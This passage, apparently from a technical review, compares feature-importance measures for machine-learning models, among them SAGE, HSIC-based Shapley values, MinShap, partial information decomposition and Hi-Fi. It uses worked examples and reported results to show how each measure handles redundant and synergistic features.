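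Covert and colleagues built their global method, SAGE, on the same principle, with predictive performance as the payoff. The payoff of a feature set $S$ is how much the model's average loss falls when it receives only those features and averages over the missing ones, given the values it has. Covert and colleagues show that this payoff is exactly $I(X_S;Y)$ if the loss is cross-entropy (log loss) and the model returns the true class probabilities. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) reaches the same payoff from a different starting point.

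SAGE uses the true label, which real models do not predict optimally. To explain the model's own output, an analyst can instead draw artificial labels from its predicted probabilities. The model is optimal for those labels by construction, so SAGE then divides the features' MI with the artificial label among the features. This MI cannot exceed the label's entropy, so it is always finite.

By definition, two perfectly correlated features have equal SAGE values. In practice, the sampling algorithm of Covert and colleagues fills in missing features without accounting for correlations. As a result, a duplicate feature that the model does not use gets a value of zero, and the exact link between SAGE values and MI no longer holds for correlated features.

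HSIC can also serve as the payoff divided among features. Fryer, Strumke and Nguyen (2021), in *Model independent feature attributions*, tried both HSIC and distance correlation as payoffs. For 10,000 samples of an exclusive-or, each input alone had an HSIC of zero and the pair had 0.32, so each input received 0.16. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular program for fitting decision trees, was nearly all concentrated on one input, although the two are equally important.

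They also compare the scores computed against the label with those computed against the model's predictions. In a simulation, the label was $X_1 + X_2 + 5X_3X_4X_5$ plus a little noise, where $X_4$ and $X_5$ were yes/no variables, but the model was a linear regression without the product term. The predictions depended more on $X_3$ than the labels did, and less on $X_4$ and $X_5$. After they added $X_3X_4X_5$ to the model, the differences disappeared. They used distance correlation and report that HSIC gives similar results.

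Ordinary HSIC is a risky payoff because adding a feature can lower it. Suppose the output is a fair bit, $Q = B$, and the table contains $B$ and an unrelated bit. With equality kernels, $B$ alone has an HSIC of 0.25, the unrelated bit has 0, and the two together have 0.125. The unrelated bit therefore gets a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(0 + 0.125 - 0.25) = -0.063$, although it should get zero. The augmented kernels of Larsen and Alexanderian would give it zero.

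### Replacing the average with the minimum

Zheng and Raskutti released MinShap, the score based on a feature's smallest improvement, in April 2026 for analysts who want to know which features they can drop. Trying every order of the features is impractical, so the program samples some orders at random and fits a model at each step. It keeps a feature only if that feature's smallest improvement exceeds a threshold based on how much the prediction errors vary.

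Zheng and Raskutti compared MinShap with three other methods on four simulated problems with 20 features and 3,000 rows. The other methods were the Lasso, the conditional independence test of Shah and Peters, and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which measures how much the prediction error grows without a feature. MinShap selected features more accurately than all three. On the first problem, they also measured how much the selected sets overlapped between repetitions, where 1 means identical sets. MinShap scored 0.98, the Shah–Peters test 0.84 and LOCO 0.71. LOCO became about as stable as MinShap when they ran it on many subsamples, but it then took much longer.

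The results on real data were less clear. When a random forest predicted house values for 20,640 Californian districts, MinShap kept only latitude, longitude and median income in every repetition. The prediction error was 0.346, compared with 0.320 for the features chosen by LOCO and 0.316 for those chosen by the Shah–Peters test, so MinShap's shorter list left out useful information. Taking a minimum makes MinShap conservative, because one estimate that is low by chance is enough to reject a feature. In the simulations, LOCO and the Shah–Peters test did better than MinShap with small samples, and MinShap became less accurate as the number of relevant features grew.

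### Measuring redundancy and synergy

Interaction information compares what two features provide together with the sum of what each provides alone:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Q) - I(X_1;Q) - I(X_2;Q).$$

Interaction information is $-1$ bit for the copies, 0 for separate parts and $+1$ for the staircase light. It is also 0 for the two features that share an irrelevant flag, which mRMR wrongly treated as copies. A negative value means more redundancy than synergy. But *Multivariate information measures* (2011) explains that both can be present at once, and that interaction information shows only the difference between them.

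To see how they can cancel, let $X_1 = (B, C_1)$, $X_2 = (B, C_2)$ and the output $Q = (B, C_1 \oplus C_2)$, where $B$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are independent fair bits. Both features carry $B$, but the second entry of $Q$ can be determined only from both together. Each feature alone provides 1 bit and the two together provide 2 bits, as they would if each determined a separate bit of the output. Interaction information is 0 in both cases. The conditional scores and Shapley values are also the same in both cases, because they depend only on these three amounts.

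Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to keep redundancy and synergy apart. Their partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information from two features into a redundant part $R$, a unique part for each feature, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and a synergistic part $S$:

$$I(X_1;Q) = R + U_1,\qquad I(X_2;Q) = R + U_2,$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Q) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

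These equations show how the other scores combine unique, redundant and synergistic information. Marginal MI is $U_1 + R$, while conditional MI is $U_1 + S$. The Shapley value is $U_1 + \tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 S$, so copies and switches get the same score. Interaction information is $S - R$.

PID has only three equations for four unknowns, so one of the parts must be defined separately. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking, for each possible output, the smaller of the amounts of information that the two features provide about it, then averaging over the outputs. This compares the amounts of information but not their content. If two independent features determine separate parts of the output and each provides 1 bit about every output, the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the features reveal different things.

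*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the Williams–Beer measure does not fully capture redundancy and proposes a replacement. *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites about a dozen further proposals for redundant, unique or synergistic information. One of them, *Quantifying unique information*, considers every joint distribution that preserves how each feature on its own relates to the output. The unique information of $X_1$ is the smallest value of $I(X_1;Q\mid X_2)$ among those distributions. The two definitions give these results in bits:

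| Case | Interaction information | Williams–Beer: $R$, each $U$, $S$ | Smallest CMI: $R$, each $U$, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | −1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Separate parts | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Shared bit plus switches | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Synergy | +1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Staircase light | +1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The definition based on the smallest CMI separates the second and third cases, which the Williams–Beer measure treats alike. The two definitions must agree on copies. If $X_2$ is redundant given $X_1$, then $U_2 + S = 0$. Both terms are nonnegative, so both are zero, and $R$ equals the marginal MI of $X_2$. The choice of definition therefore does not affect whether a feature is completely redundant, which conditional MI already determines, but it matters when features share only some of their information.

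Either definition in the table can classify information from independent features as redundant, as wind in the Gaussian example shows. A very poor thermometer, with $\alpha = 0.5$, would have the same joint distribution with the output as wind. This thermometer is redundant given $X_1$, so its unique information must be zero. Both definitions depend only on how each feature on its own relates to the output, so wind's unique information must be zero too. Wind's 0.091 nats are therefore classified as redundant with temperature, even though the two are independent and the model adds them. An analyst who used $R$ to choose which columns to delete would remove wind and lose 0.347 nats, all of it classified as synergy.

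PID also becomes unwieldy with many features, since three features produce 18 parts and four produce 166. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that researchers agree more on some aspects of the framework than on others. Methods for explaining models mostly use PID's terms but measure the parts in simpler ways.

### Model-based alternatives

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, collect a feature's SHAP values (Shapley values for individual predictions) over all rows into one vector. For a pair of features, they split each feature's vector into synergy, redundancy and independence. Synergy is the part that points in the same direction as the pair's interaction effects. Redundancy is the part of the remainder that points in the same direction as the other feature's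 remainder, and independence is the rest. The squared lengths of the three parts, as shares of the original vector's squared length, add up to 100%.

They tested this on 1,000 rows and the model

$$f = \sin(2\pi x_1)\,\sin\!\Big(2\pi\,\frac{x_2+x_3}{2}\Big) + x_4 + x_5,$$

where $x_3$ was a copy of $x_2$. The redundancy between $x_2$ and $x_3$ was 100%, and it was zero for every other pair. The synergy of $x_1$ with $x_2$ was 100%, but that of $x_2$ with $x_1$ was 79%. Unlike a single score, this table names the duplicate.

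The test was easy, however, because all the other features were independent. The method can give misleading results for correlated features if the SHAP values ignore correlations. In the heat-loss model, $Q = X_1 - X_2$, such SHAP vectors consist of the values of $X_1$ and $-X_2$, and the features don't interact. If the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, their redundancy is $0.9^2 = 81\%$, although both are needed to calculate $Q$.

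*Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (Ontivero-Ortega, Fania and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction error in place of information. Its method, Hi-Fi, measures how much the mean squared error falls when a feature is added to a model that already has some set of other features. A search finds the sets that minimize and maximize this reduction.

- The unique score is the smallest reduction.
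- The redundant score is the reduction when the feature is used alone, minus the smallest.
- The synergistic score is the largest reduction, minus the reduction when the feature is used alone.

The unique score is therefore the minimum that MinShap uses, and the three scores add up to the maximum that Catav and colleagues use. For the Gaussian example, in units of the output's variance (1.5 in total), the scores are:

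| Feature | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (accurate thermometer) | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0 |
| $X_2$ (cheap thermometer) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| $X_3$ (wind) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows that most of the information from the accurate thermometer is also available elsewhere, that the cheap one can be dropped, and that wind contributes separate information. The search also returns the set that produced the smallest reduction, so the analyst learns which features overlap. When there are too many features to try every set, Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues add features to the set one at a time.

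One application of Hi-Fi used data on deaths from Alzheimer's disease in 107 Italian provinces over five years, with 535 rows and 32 features. Mortality from circulatory disease had the highest total predictive power, but most of that power was redundant. Redundancy was generally high among the mortality rates for other diseases. Ozone and nitrogen dioxide had the highest unique scores, and air pollutants were also the most synergistic group. In a second data set, on 6,497 wines, density ranked near the top for unique, redundant and synergistic scores. It also had the highest Shapley effect, but that single number does not separate the three contributions.

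Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues suggest that the pollutants act together and that urban green space may modify their effects. Green space had a correlation of only −0.07 with mortality but notable synergy with pollution. But the model was a linear regression, in which the effect of one feature never depends on another. Synergy in such a model means that correlated features mask each other's effects. In the heat-loss model, each temperature reduces the squared error by 0.01 alone and by 0.19 once the other is known, so its synergistic score is 0.18. Yet a one-degree change in either temperature has the same effect whatever the other temperature is. The synergy scores therefore show that the pollutants predict mortality better in combination, but they are not evidence that green space changes the effect of pollution.
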